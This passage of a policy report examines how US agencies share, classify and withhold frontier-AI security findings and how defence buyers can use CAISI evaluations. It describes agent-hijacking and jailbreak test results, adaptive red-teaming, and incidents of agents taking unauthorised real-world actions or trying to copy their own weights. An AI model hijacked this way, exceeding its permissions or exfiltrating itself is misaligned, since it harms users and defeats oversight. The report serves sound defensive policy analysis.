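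Delay also destroys evidence. An executive at the security company Mitiga wrote in the TechRadar article that organisations typically keep the relevant logs for 90 days. If the Australian agency did so, its records of 18 June would have expired on 16 September, so its staff would have had six days after OpenAI's notice to save them. Mitiga sells help with such investigations, so the executive has a commercial interest in the problem, but any victim that keeps logs for 90 days would lose them on the same schedule.

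An earlier notice would have been less complete, since in early August OpenAI may not have known how the model got in or whether it had taken anything. A short first message followed by updates would have solved that problem, and an agency can preserve its logs without knowing those details.

Under either Senate bill, OpenAI would have reported to the Pentagon, which has no stated duty to notify the Australian government. The voluntary October practices recommend that developers notify the owner of a compromised system, so in this respect they would have served Australia better than either bill.

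### What the institute and defence agencies owe each other

From October 2024 to June 2026, President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, NSM-25, set the procedure for American agencies. If the AI Safety Institute or another agency concluded that a model's capabilities could significantly harm public safety, the institute was to be the government's main channel for telling the developer and recommending what to do about it.

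The memorandum also required agencies that carried out or funded safety tests of AI to share the results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified and controlled information. The institute had to report its own findings to the president at least once a year and give the report to other agencies as appropriate. Both deadlines are slow for a model that is about to launch.

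A single channel had practical advantages. If NSA testers found that a model could break into a water plant, the developer would hear about it from the office that already knew its engineers, and the institute could check whether its own tests had missed the problem. But the extra step could easily take days if the result was secret.

Trump's national-security memorandum of June 2026 replaced NSM-25, so no presidential instruction now supports the channel from CAISI to developers. Developers may well still hear from CAISI first, but the NSA can now approach them directly.

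No public law, order or agreement now appears to require either CAISI or the Defense Department to notify the other of a dangerous finding. Neither Executive Order 14409 nor NIST's public description of the TRAINS Taskforce contains such a requirement. A classified instruction or an unpublished memorandum could contain one.

Under the October practices, developers are asked to inform both CAISI and the NSA's centre directly, so neither has to wait for the other to pass on the news. This partly closes the gap, but it covers only control incidents that developers volunteer to report, not dangers that government testers discover themselves.

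The House defence bill could improve how reports of AI incidents are shared within the Pentagon. The House Armed Services Committee's summary describes a programme to report, track, analyse and remediate such incidents. MeriTalk reports that the programme would extend from development and testing to procurement and operation. At present, a soldier who notices that an AI assistant acts on false log entries may have no obvious person to tell. A central register would at least group that report with similar ones from other units, and someone could then report the pattern to CAISI.

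The programme would also include provisions for protected disclosures, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), which calls other details of the May draft vague. This protection matters for employees because the first person to notice a defect may work for the office that chose the product.

On the civilian side, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* would have NIST run a programme for voluntary reports of AI flaws, in consultation with CISA. If both bills became law, the government would have a civilian register and a military one, and Congress would still have to decide whether an entry in one should trigger a notice to the other.

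Britain seems to have no published duty of this kind either, so the Ministry of Defence relies on the institute's cooperation. That is less worrying while the institute can test the models and its staff talk to defence scientists regularly. It would become a problem if a key official left or the two bodies disagreed about a finding.

A tester may itself have to report an incident. The UK AI Security Institute did so on 4 August 2026, after agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs of a July evaluation, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. In such a case the institute is in the position a developer usually occupies, because it holds the logs, may be embarrassed, and is relied on by outsiders for a warning. A notification rule that binds only companies would not cover the institute.

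A modest duty between agencies could require each side to notify the other within 72 hours of a serious finding. The notice would give the developer's name, the kind of danger, the level of secrecy and a person to call. It would contain no prompts or code, so the developer could agree to it in advance without revealing much. Details could follow once the two sides had settled the secrecy and confidentiality questions. An intelligence agency would probably insist on an exception for software vulnerabilities it has decided to withhold.

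### How serious a finding must be

U.S. Senator Gillibrand's June bill shows how hard it is to set a threshold for reporting. It covers models with a "materially increased capability for cyber offense". Almost every new frontier model has this compared with the last, so developers could end up filing a report for every release. The bill also covers material vulnerabilities that could permit misuse of a model. On a broad reading, these include any reliable method of defeating a safeguard, and testers find such methods all the time. The bill calls for the department to issue guidance with examples of what is reportable, and in practice that guidance would determine the threshold.

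A low reporting threshold catches threats whose importance is not yet clear. Suppose three developers each see an agent try to copy its own weights and fail. Each could reasonably dismiss the event as a curiosity, but an official who received all three reports would suspect a common cause. Under a high threshold, the official would receive none of them because no single event did any damage.

Reports of control incidents seem unlikely to overwhelm officials, though that is the usual objection. A TechRadar article counted more than 80 cases at four companies between July and October 2026, of which the companies had disclosed about 30. That rate implies roughly 240 a year, so if each report took one working day to assess, a single analyst could almost keep up. Safeguard failures are far more numerous, because a developer's automated tests can produce thousands in a night. Sending each one to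 the Pentagon would make it hard to find the few that a foreign service is actually using.

The effect on developers is a stronger reason for caution. As with purchasing decisions, a company might lend the institutes fewer models if every weakness they found went automatically to the Defense Department. Companies would also have a reason to test their own models less, because more thorough testing finds more reportable behaviour.

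A reporting duty that applies to every large developer, whether or not it works with CAISI, gives companies less reason to avoid the institute, because they would have to report the same capability anyway. A company might still stay away in the hope that nobody finds the capability. A ban on using reports to compare bidders would also help, as far as anyone could enforce it.

Treating urgent and routine information differently also helps. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from a formal notice to a designated authority. Near misses and ordinary safeguard failures suit a regular exchange, perhaps a monthly summary without trade secrets. A stolen model, an agent loose in someone else's network or a model's new ability to help with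 a biological weapon warrants a phone call the same day and a written report within 72 hours.

The monthly summaries would need a common format. Eurasia Review argues for near-miss reports that organisations and countries can compare, each stating the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says NIST plans to study what AI-specific reporting needs and may add a section on misuse and malfunction to its main incident-response guide. That section would be welcome, because a robustness defect that makes an Army assistant unreliable is often neither a cyber attack nor an agent acting on its own, and the existing American rules and the October practices mostly don't cover such defects.

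## Findings that are kept secret

A duty to report a finding achieves little if the person who needs the report isn't allowed to read it. American officials can classify a finding, keep a software flaw secret so that spies can use it, or tell an institute to stop publishing. These decisions fall under different rules, and outsiders can contest hardly any of them.

### How a finding becomes classified

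Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets four conditions for classifying information. The government must own the information, have produced it or control it. It must concern one of eight subjects, which include intelligence methods, weapons of mass destruction and the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security. An official must reasonably expect disclosure to cause damage and be able to describe that damage. The official must also have "original classification authority", which belongs to the president, the vice president, certain agency heads and the people to whom they delegate it.

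The commerce secretary can classify information up to the Secret level under a companion order, but a CAISI scientist normally can't classify anything. A scientist who gets a result that seems to need classification has to protect it and send it to an agency with the relevant expertise and authority. That agency has 30 days to decide whether to classify it, which is as long as the entire early-access period in the NSA's testing scheme.

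Most classified documents are marked because they copy or summarise material that was already classified. Whoever writes one has to carry the marking over, and needs no special authority to do so. An analyst who adds one Secret paragraph to CAISI's results therefore produces a Secret document, even if the other paragraphs keep lower markings. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, without any official's decision. A model's accurate answer about the design of a nuclear weapon might therefore be secret as soon as it appears on a tester's screen, which is a good reason to leave such tests to the Energy Department's laboratories.

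Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified information if it reveals a connection that the individual items don't, and if that connection meets the order's conditions. Suppose CAISI finds that a model can break into 12 of 40 types of industrial controller, and public purchasing records show which controllers the Army's bases use for their power supply. Neither list is classified, but together they show which bases an enemy with this model could black out, so an official could reasonably classify the combined list.

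The Pentagon's independent testing office has removed all its public reports on weapons programmes from its website, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A defence official justified the removal by saying that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. Only people with a Defense Department access card can now read the collection, some of which had been public for years. The law requires the office to post its annual reports online. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that publication helps ensure that the department fixes dangerous defects. The official's concern is reasonable because models are good at searching long documents. But a foreign service that wanted the old reports has surely kept copies, and the same reasoning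 would justify withdrawing almost any large collection of test results, including CAISI's.

In the controller example, CAISI's testers keep their own measurements, but testers without clearances can't check whether the analyst interpreted those measurements correctly. The developer wants to know how the model broke in so that it can train the model not to do it. To see that finding, its engineers would need clearances, a government sponsor and an approved room, and foreign citizens generally can't get an American clearance. Sharing the report with a British partner would require a separate decision, subject to originator control. Even an engineer with every permission may be unable to use the finding, because they can't type a Secret prompt into the company's ordinary test system to see whether a repair worked.

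The order bars officials from classifying information to hide an error, avoid embarrassment, restrain competition or delay the release of something that doesn't need protection. People who lawfully hold the information can challenge its classification, and an interagency panel hears appeals. Outsiders can request a declassification review, but they have to describe the document well enough for officials to find it, which is hard if they don't know it exists. A developer has a more practical remedy, which is to reproduce the finding. A general hint about industrial controllers may be enough for its engineers to do this, and the government can't normally classify what a company discovers with its own staff and computers.

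### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Any agency that both defends networks and breaks into them faces a conflict when it finds a software flaw. The NSA exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years with a tool called EternalBlue. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, reportedly after the NSA learned of the tool's theft and warned the company. Hackers published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world, disrupting about a third of England's National Health Service trusts. Many victims had not installed the patch, but they would have had years rather than weeks to do so if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it.

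The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the US government's procedure for deciding whether to tell a supplier about a flaw in its product or keep the flaw secret. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome. The White House published a charter for the process in November 2017. The charter covers newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known, and treats a flaw as publicly known if the supplier is aware of it.

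The Equities Review Board has ten members: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The NSA and Cyber Command take part through the Defense Department. Commerce, CAISI's parent department, has a vote, but the charter predates CAISI and gives it no role. A White House cyber official directs the process, and the NSA, which probably submits most of the flaws, provides the secretariat.

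| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The agency that found the flaw recommends disclosing or restricting it | As soon as practicable |
| Notice | The secretariat alerts the other members | One business day |
| Response | Members with a stake agree or object | Five business days |
| Discussion | The agencies that disagree look for a compromise | Seven business days |
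| Decision | The board decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote | The board meets monthly, or sooner if needed |
| Disclosure | If the board chooses disclosure, the submitting agency usually tells the supplier | Seven business days where possible |

The board's members consider how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the same flaw, how much harm an attack could do and whether the supplier could fix the flaw. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations, taking into account whether another method would work as well. They also consider how companies and foreign partners would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw. An agency that loses the vote can appeal through the National Security Council's process for settling disagreements between departments. If the government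 keeps a flaw secret, the board reconsiders the decision every year.

The charter has a large exception for flaws that are subject to agreements with partners or connected with sensitive operations. The originating agency records these flaws internally and reports them to the board's chair, and the details are in a classified annex. Flaws covered by a confidentiality agreement between CAISI and a developer might fall within the exception. In its unclassified report for 2023, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said the government had disclosed 39 flaws, 10 of which it had already considered in earlier years. The Office did not say how many flaws agencies kept secret, so outsiders cannot tell what share the government disclosed.

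### Flaws in models and flaws that models find

If a model finds an unknown flaw in a web server during a CAISI test, the charter covers the flaw. Its definition depends on what the flaw is and who knows about it, not on whether a person or a program found it. But the charter exempts flaws found through security research if the finders intend to disclose them quickly, so CAISI could probably tell the server's maintainers without waiting for the board. If the model's developer finds the same flaw in its own tests and tells no one in government, the process doesn't apply, and the company alone decides whom to warn.

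Weaknesses in the models themselves fit the charter's definition of a vulnerability less well. It defines one as a weakness in an information system that someone could exploit or that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A false log entry that makes an Army AI assistant send documents to an enemy meets that definition, but a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent fits it badly, because the chatbot's information stays confidential, intact and available. Nor is a dangerous capability a vulnerability in any ordinary sense. The charter also excludes the misuse of a product's existing features to make it operate in a non-standard way, which is a fair description of many methods of defeating safeguards.

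This gap could favour secrecy. An NSA team that found a reliable way round a model's safeguards might conclude that the charter didn't apply and keep the method without consulting anyone. If the charter did apply, Commerce or the Treasury could argue that criminals would soon find the same method, so the developer should be told. The White House could close the gap fairly easily by requiring agencies to submit any working method for defeating a safeguard if they want to withhold it from the developer for more than, say, a week.

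The process is also slow for a model that is about to launch. Notice, response and discussion can take 13 business days before a disputed flaw reaches the board, and a 30-day access period may contain only 19 business days. In the hypothetical case of the water-plant controller, the NSA had five business days left when it confirmed the result. The other agencies' first response would have been due after the trusted partners received the model. The NSA could still have warned the developer about the capability, because the charter covers only the flaw in the controller. But it might have hesitated, because a developer that knows its model can break into a particular controller can soon work out how.

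### The Treasury's clearinghouse

Volume is another difficulty for the board, since a committee that meets monthly could not debate each of the more than 1,000 vulnerabilities that the two British pilots found. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 provides for a body better suited to large numbers. It gave the treasury secretary until 2 July 2026 to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The secretary had to consult the National Cyber Director, the defense secretary through the NSA director, and the homeland security secretary through CISA.

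The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws so that companies don't duplicate one another's scans or mistake them for attacks. It also finds flaws itself, and it checks reported ones because many that models report turn out to be harmless. It then decides which repairs are most urgent and helps distribute them.

Putting the Treasury in charge makes some sense because it already leads federal efforts to protect the financial system, and banks have a strong interest in quick repairs. The clause oddly omits the Commerce Department. Commerce's NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, the government's public catalogue of software flaws, and its institute tests the models that find such flaws. The order names only the treasury secretary as operator, though the secretary could still ask NIST for help.

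The clause doesn't mention the equities process. A bank might report a flaw to the clearinghouse to get it repaired, and the NSA, which helped design the clearinghouse, might recognise the flaw as a way into a foreign ministry's systems. The order contains no rule on whether the agency may see such reports or ask for a delay. Even giving the repair a low priority would allow the agency a few extra weeks of access. The simplest safeguard would be a rule that flaws reported by companies always go to the supplier, and that the board considers only flaws that agencies found themselves. Without that rule, a company with a valuable finding would be safer telling the supplier directly.

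### The cryptography statement of December 2026

In a statement on 2 December 2026, for example, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA warned about the cryptographic weaknesses that American developers had disclosed, but withheld the finding itself. The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", which does not rule out an immediate threat to a few systems or a widespread one later.

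According to The Paypers (2026), the agencies also told the public to expect such capabilities to be widely used, including by criminals and America's adversaries, and urged industry and government to upgrade faster. They linked the statement to Executive Order 14412 of June 2026, which is meant to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. The administration said it was increasing contact with companies in critical sectors, including finance, energy and healthcare, to give them the information they need to upgrade.

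The agencies did not name the affected systems or give technical requirements or a timetable. A hospital's network manager therefore can't tell from the statement whether any hospital equipment is at risk. The manager also can't be sure that moving to post-quantum methods would help, because the discoveries might affect one of them. By contrast, in 2022 two mathematicians published an attack that broke SIKE, a candidate in NIST's post-quantum competition, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Everyone could then see which system to abandon.

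There are good reasons for saying less in December. Replacing an encryption method in bank machines and medical devices can take years, and publishing the technique before anyone had a replacement would help attackers before it helped defenders. The companies may also have disclosed preliminary results that the agencies wanted to check. But even without the details, the statement has a drawback, because every foreign intelligence service with a capable model can learn from it that there is something to find.

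It is unclear whether the equities process applied. Its charter requires agencies to refer flaws in NSA-approved cryptography to the NSA, which then submits them to the process. A flaw reported by a company may not count as one the government "discovered", and a mathematical method often has no single supplier to notify. The developers are still free to warn the people who maintain the affected software, unless they have agreed not to.

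### The halt to CAISI's reports

In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Wall Street Journal reported the instruction on 9 June, citing unnamed sources. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave it. CAISI was expected to continue testing internally and working with other agencies.

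The reported reason was growing concern that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. There may also have been a bureaucratic reason, though that wouldn't show that the security concern was insincere. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. According to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, Cairncross' office reportedly led much of the order's drafting. The office would naturally want the government's position to come from the new scheme rather than from CAISI.

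Accounts differ on how much the instruction covers. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, described an order to stop public reports on the capabilities of leading models. Transformer wrote in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessment reports. In November the Associated Press reported more broadly that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

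CAISI's later publications show that the broadest version of the claim is wrong. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, but it quotes a company valuation from 17 July, so it must have appeared later. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. Both assessments concern Chinese models. In October CAISI issued the incident practices with the NSA and CISA, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reported.

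The same month, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for models, published DualChem, a benchmark of 600 dual-use chemistry questions developed with CAISI. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly and usually answered even when they identified a question as dual-use. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale did the work under a cooperative research agreement. A partner company can therefore still publish findings about leading models.

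The instruction most likely stopped separate reports on American models but still allowed guidance, joint research and assessments of Chinese models. This can't be confirmed without the text, and officials may instead have made exceptions. Some results for American models are still public. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report includes scores for Mythos Preview, which earned 57.2% of the available points in a test of building software attacks, compared with 21.4% for the Chinese model. CAISI ran the test with Mythos' outer safeguards switched off, so the score is close to the kind of information an official worried about misuse might want to hide.

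### The replies from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected first. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, Budd (2026) argued that publishing findings helps later researchers and the field of AI testing. He pointed out that CAISI's public reports on Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. Budd supported the NSA's involvement and thought it should work with CAISI. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which still allows officials to withhold much.

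In June 2026, U.S. export controls made Anthropic withdraw two models. The Commerce Department cited a national-security concern without disclosing what it was, and later accounts described it as a narrow finding about how to defeat a safeguard. Five senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote about the controls on 3 August in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). They asked how officials distinguish an isolated failure of that kind from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, whether outside experts could take part in the benchmarking, and how a company could rebut the evidence against it, which is hard to do if the company isn't allowed to see that evidence.

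Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Commerce on 13 August why it had blocked CAISI's assessments. Khanna (2026) also complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, which it was supposed to study and, where appropriate, publish under the administration's own AI Action Plan. The GLM-5.2 report partly supports his complaint, as it covers capabilities, security and safeguards but has no section on censorship. A fear of helping hackers is unlikely to explain that omission, though a shortage of staff could.

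On 19 August the Commerce Department removed commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data from its scientific integrity policy, and dropped a provision for independent review, according to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026). That letter is mainly about economic statistics. A letter on the same change from Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator, named NIST among the department's scientific bodies. Neither letter claims that anyone used the new policy against CAISI, but a scientist there who suspects that an official is withholding a result for political reasons can no longer cite those commitments.

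### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The case for secrecy is strongest for an unrepaired flaw, a working attack prompt or a detailed laboratory procedure, because an enemy can use these immediately. A score is less dangerous. Nobody can learn to attack a browser from knowing that Mythos captured 57.2% of the points, though a foreign service might use the score to decide which model to steal.

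An evaluator can keep test questions from developers and still publish the results. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that the company withholds the DualChem test data so that the questions are new to the models, but Scale still published the overall scores.

Outsiders can't correct errors in secret findings. CAISI's July report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, a software-attack test, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 gives the same model 24% on the same benchmark. The difference may come from a different setup or a later rerun, and it doesn't change the conclusion that Kimi K3 scored higher, at 32%. But any reader can notice the discrepancy and ask about it. Only cleared reviewers, a much smaller group, could catch a similar discrepancy near the threshold of the NSA's secret benchmark.

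When findings are kept secret, civilian users lose warnings they could act on. The two institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before the date by which its developer planned to make the model available for anyone to download. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without human help. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks if someone first gave it access, but cautioned that the simulation had no active defenders. A small firm or clinic could respond by tightening access to its network, while attackers could learn very little from the report that they could not learn by downloading the model. An equally useful warning about an American model might now stay inside government.

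The Associated Press compared the situation with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles, share the results and set standards that reduce deaths. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a detailed account of a model's weak safeguards would help a criminal defeat them in a way that crash test results don't help anyone crash a car. It works better for robustness defects, since a buyer who learns that an assistant often follows false instructions can avoid the product or restrict what it does, and the warning needn't include a working attack.

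Secrecy has damaged trust in NIST before. In 2006 it approved a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted, and the following year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have built in a back door. Leaked NSA documents revived the suspicion in 2013, and NIST advised people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it. CAISI needs foreign governments and companies to believe its results, especially when it finds that a Chinese model is unsafe. If it publishes findings about Chinese models but withholds comparable ones about American models, some of those governments and companies will dismiss its reports as trade policy, however careful the measurements are.

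### Summaries, delayed release and separate annexes

A public summary is the easiest compromise. The Kimi K3 assessment, for example, gives the tasks, the number of attempts, the average result and the ways in which the test was unrealistic, but no usable attack. UK AISI publishes many of its cyber results in a similar way. A summary as bare as the cryptography statement gives readers a conclusion but no way to assess it or act on it. The agencies could have told different users what to do, for example by saying whether ordinary websites were affected or whether operators should wait for a software update. If even that would have identified the flaw, they could at least have promised a date for the next statement.

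Delayed release works well for software flaws because they have a natural publication date. Many security researchers give a supplier about 90 days to prepare a fix before they publish, and they may wait longer so that users can install it. Officials could do the same with a classified flaw, because Executive Order 13526 lets them tie declassification to an event such as the release of a fix. If they can't set an earlier date or event, the usual classification period is ten years.

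Dangerous capabilities have no repair date after which findings about them can be published, but those findings may not stay sensitive for long. According to UK AISI's figures, open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skills by only four to seven months, so a report on a closed model's hacking ability may lose most of its sensitivity within a year. Officials could review such reports every six months and publish them unless someone gives a specific reason not to. Reports on biology may need to stay secret for longer, because a model's advice on growing a virus remains dangerous even when other models can give it too.

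A classified annex works well when only a small part of a finding is sensitive. The five senators asked for their answers in this form. Intelligence agencies have long written reports with a "tear line", and the text below it can go to readers with lower clearances. In the controller example, CAISI could publish that a model broke into 12 of 40 controller types, warn the manufacturers privately, and keep the list of Army bases in the NSA's annex. The testers, the developer and the British institute could then read the part they need.

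The public part of a report can give a different impression from the classified annex. Officials might report that a model passed most of its tests and mention the one alarming failure only in the annex. An inspector general or cleared congressional staff could compare the two texts before publication, which would add a few days. An urgent warning could be published first and checked afterwards. Testers can make a report easier to split by keeping scores, prompts and intelligence in separate files from the first day. They can then release the scores the same week, instead of asking a classification officer to go through a mixed document line by line.

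## What defence buyers can do with an institute's results

The model an institute tests is only one part of the system a defence office buys. The Army's maintenance-log assistant, for instance, would combine a model with the Army's own records, permission to order parts or send messages, the supplier's filters and perhaps fine-tuning (further training on the buyer's examples). Any of these can make the assistant safer or more dangerous than the model alone. An enemy may also study the finished assistant for months and attack it in ways no tester tried. A buyer can use an institute's results to decide which products to doubt and what to test first, but the results can't show that a particular system is fit for a particular job.

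### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek's models

CAISI has published two evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The first, released on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

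To test for hijacking, the staff hid malicious instructions in material that an agent had to read during an ordinary task. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents based on the leading American models. In simulations, some sent phishing emails, ran malware or passed on users' login details. The staff also made openly malicious requests using a common method of getting past safeguards. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

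The Army office should care more about the hijacking result, because an enemy who can insert a false log entry doesn't need an account on the system. The 94% figure describes what a malicious user could get out of the model, and the office chooses its own users. But NIST's summary gives only the ratio between the two hijacking rates. If the American rate was 1%, DeepSeek's was 12%, and if it was 5%, DeepSeek's was 60%. A buyer needs the actual rates, since even the better product may be hijacked too often for the job.

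The second evaluation, which appeared on 1 May 2026, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks in five fields (CAISI, 2026). The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
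| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32%, estimated from a sample | 46% | 71% |

CAISI also combined all the results into one score per model, on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. If DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should have about a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 about a 93% chance.

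DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 performing about as well as American models that were roughly two months old. CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The difference came partly from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including PortBench and the ARC puzzles. CAISI kept or obtained these in unpublished form so that no model could have trained on the answers. It had also committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results. Independent testing of this kind is probably the most useful service an institute can offer a contracting officer, who otherwise has only results from tests the vendor chose.

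The May evaluation contains no security results, so buyers can't tell from it whether DeepSeek had fixed the earlier weaknesses. CAISI did test DeepSeek V4's security for its July report on GLM-5.2. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and CAISI judged it probably more robust than the other open-weight models. But it was less resistant than the American closed models to attacks that an automated system tailored to each model. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers without extra filters, and warned that they might behave differently through a company's online service.

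Results also go out of date quickly. In September 2025, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By May 2026, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, so a buyer still relying on the September comparison would have wrongly expected the American model to be cheaper.

### How repetition turns a small failure rate into a large one

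If a false log entry hijacks the assistant in 1% of attempts, and the outcome of one attempt doesn't affect the others, an attacker's chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. An attacker who can write to the log once a day would probably succeed within a year.

The same arithmetic limits what a buyer can learn from a test. If the true success rate is 1%, testers who make 300 attempts still have a 5% chance of seeing no successes. Seeing none in 300 attempts therefore gives roughly 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, which isn't low enough if an enemy can also try 300 times. To hold that enemy's chance of succeeding at least once to 5%, the rate would have to be about 0.017% per attempt, and testers would need about 17,500 attempts without a success to show it with the same confidence. Automated tests on that scale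 are possible, but removing the assistant's permission to send messages outside the unit would be cheaper and safer.

Real attempts are seldom independent. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a January 2025 experiment in which staff tried to make an agent based on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five malicious tasks. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average, and the average rose to 80% after 25 attempts at each task. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be less than one in a billion. An average hides differences between tasks. If an attack always works eventually on four tasks and never on the fifth, the average will stop at 80% however long the attacker continues.

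A stable weakness has the same effect. Suppose the 1% rate arises because the attack always works on one log format in a hundred and never on the others. An enemy could fail 300 times against a unit that uses a safe format but succeed on the first attempt against a unit that uses the vulnerable one, so an average rate across the Army would describe neither unit.

Attackers also learn from their failures, so the simple calculation is too optimistic. When CAISI and UK AISI testers developed new attacks specifically for the Claude model, the success rate rose from 11% to 81% on tasks they had not used during development. Attackers can also reuse an attack that works. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models and beat every model at least once. Some of their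 attacks worked on several models and in different settings. If the Army installed the same assistant in 300 depots, an attack that worked at one might work at all of them.

Defenders can lower the odds again by noticing failed attempts and blocking the source, so the calculation isn't a forecast. It's still a good reason for buyers to ask, before accepting a 1% failure rate, how many tries an attacker would get.

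### Setting requirements and choosing a supplier

A requirement such as "the assistant shall resist hijacking" is almost useless, because any vendor can claim to meet it. An institute's published method lets the buyer write a testable requirement. The Army office could require a stated number of attempts per malicious task, attacks developed against the actual product, and separate results for each task. Separate results matter because sending a harmless email to the wrong person is a less serious failure than running an enemy's program. The office has to choose the tasks itself, since CAISI's standard scenarios involve emails, calendars and documents rather than orders for tank parts.

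The office can use an institute's results as a first screen when it compares suppliers. If one product is hijacked 12 times as often as another, the office has good reason to demand more evidence from its supplier. A two-point difference on a science benchmark is too small to justify that demand, especially if the margins of error overlap. The office also cannot simply buy the most capable model, because CAISI found in the red-teaming contest that more capable models were not reliably more resistant to attack. It should test the finalists on the same sample of real logs, with the same tools and permissions, while Army testers try to mislead them. The office should keep confidential institute results out of the ranking unless the developer has agreed to their use.

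Congress has already made most of these decisions about DeepSeek. Representative Darin LaHood hoped the September findings would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). In December, section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 barred the Defense Department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek or from companies in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes that the defense secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, evaluation or certain national security work. CAISI's results could help an official decide whether to grant a waiver, or explain to a supplier why it must not build its product on a downloaded DeepSeek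 model.

The evaluation methods that CAISI is developing with the General Services Administration could save an Army office some work. The office would need to adapt them to account for its own adversaries, because a civilian agency buying an assistant to summarise correspondence doesn't normally expect some of it to come from a foreign army.

### Putting security into the contract

Once the office has chosen a supplier, the contract determines whether a later finding leads to a repair. An institute's result covers one version on one date, so the contract should identify that version and require the supplier to disclose any change to the model, its filters or its instructions. It should also allow the Army to attack the product and to publish or share what it learns, since a supplier's standard terms may forbid both. A deadline for repairs and a duty to report newly discovered threats, such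 as the 72-hour duty in the Senate proposals, would also help.

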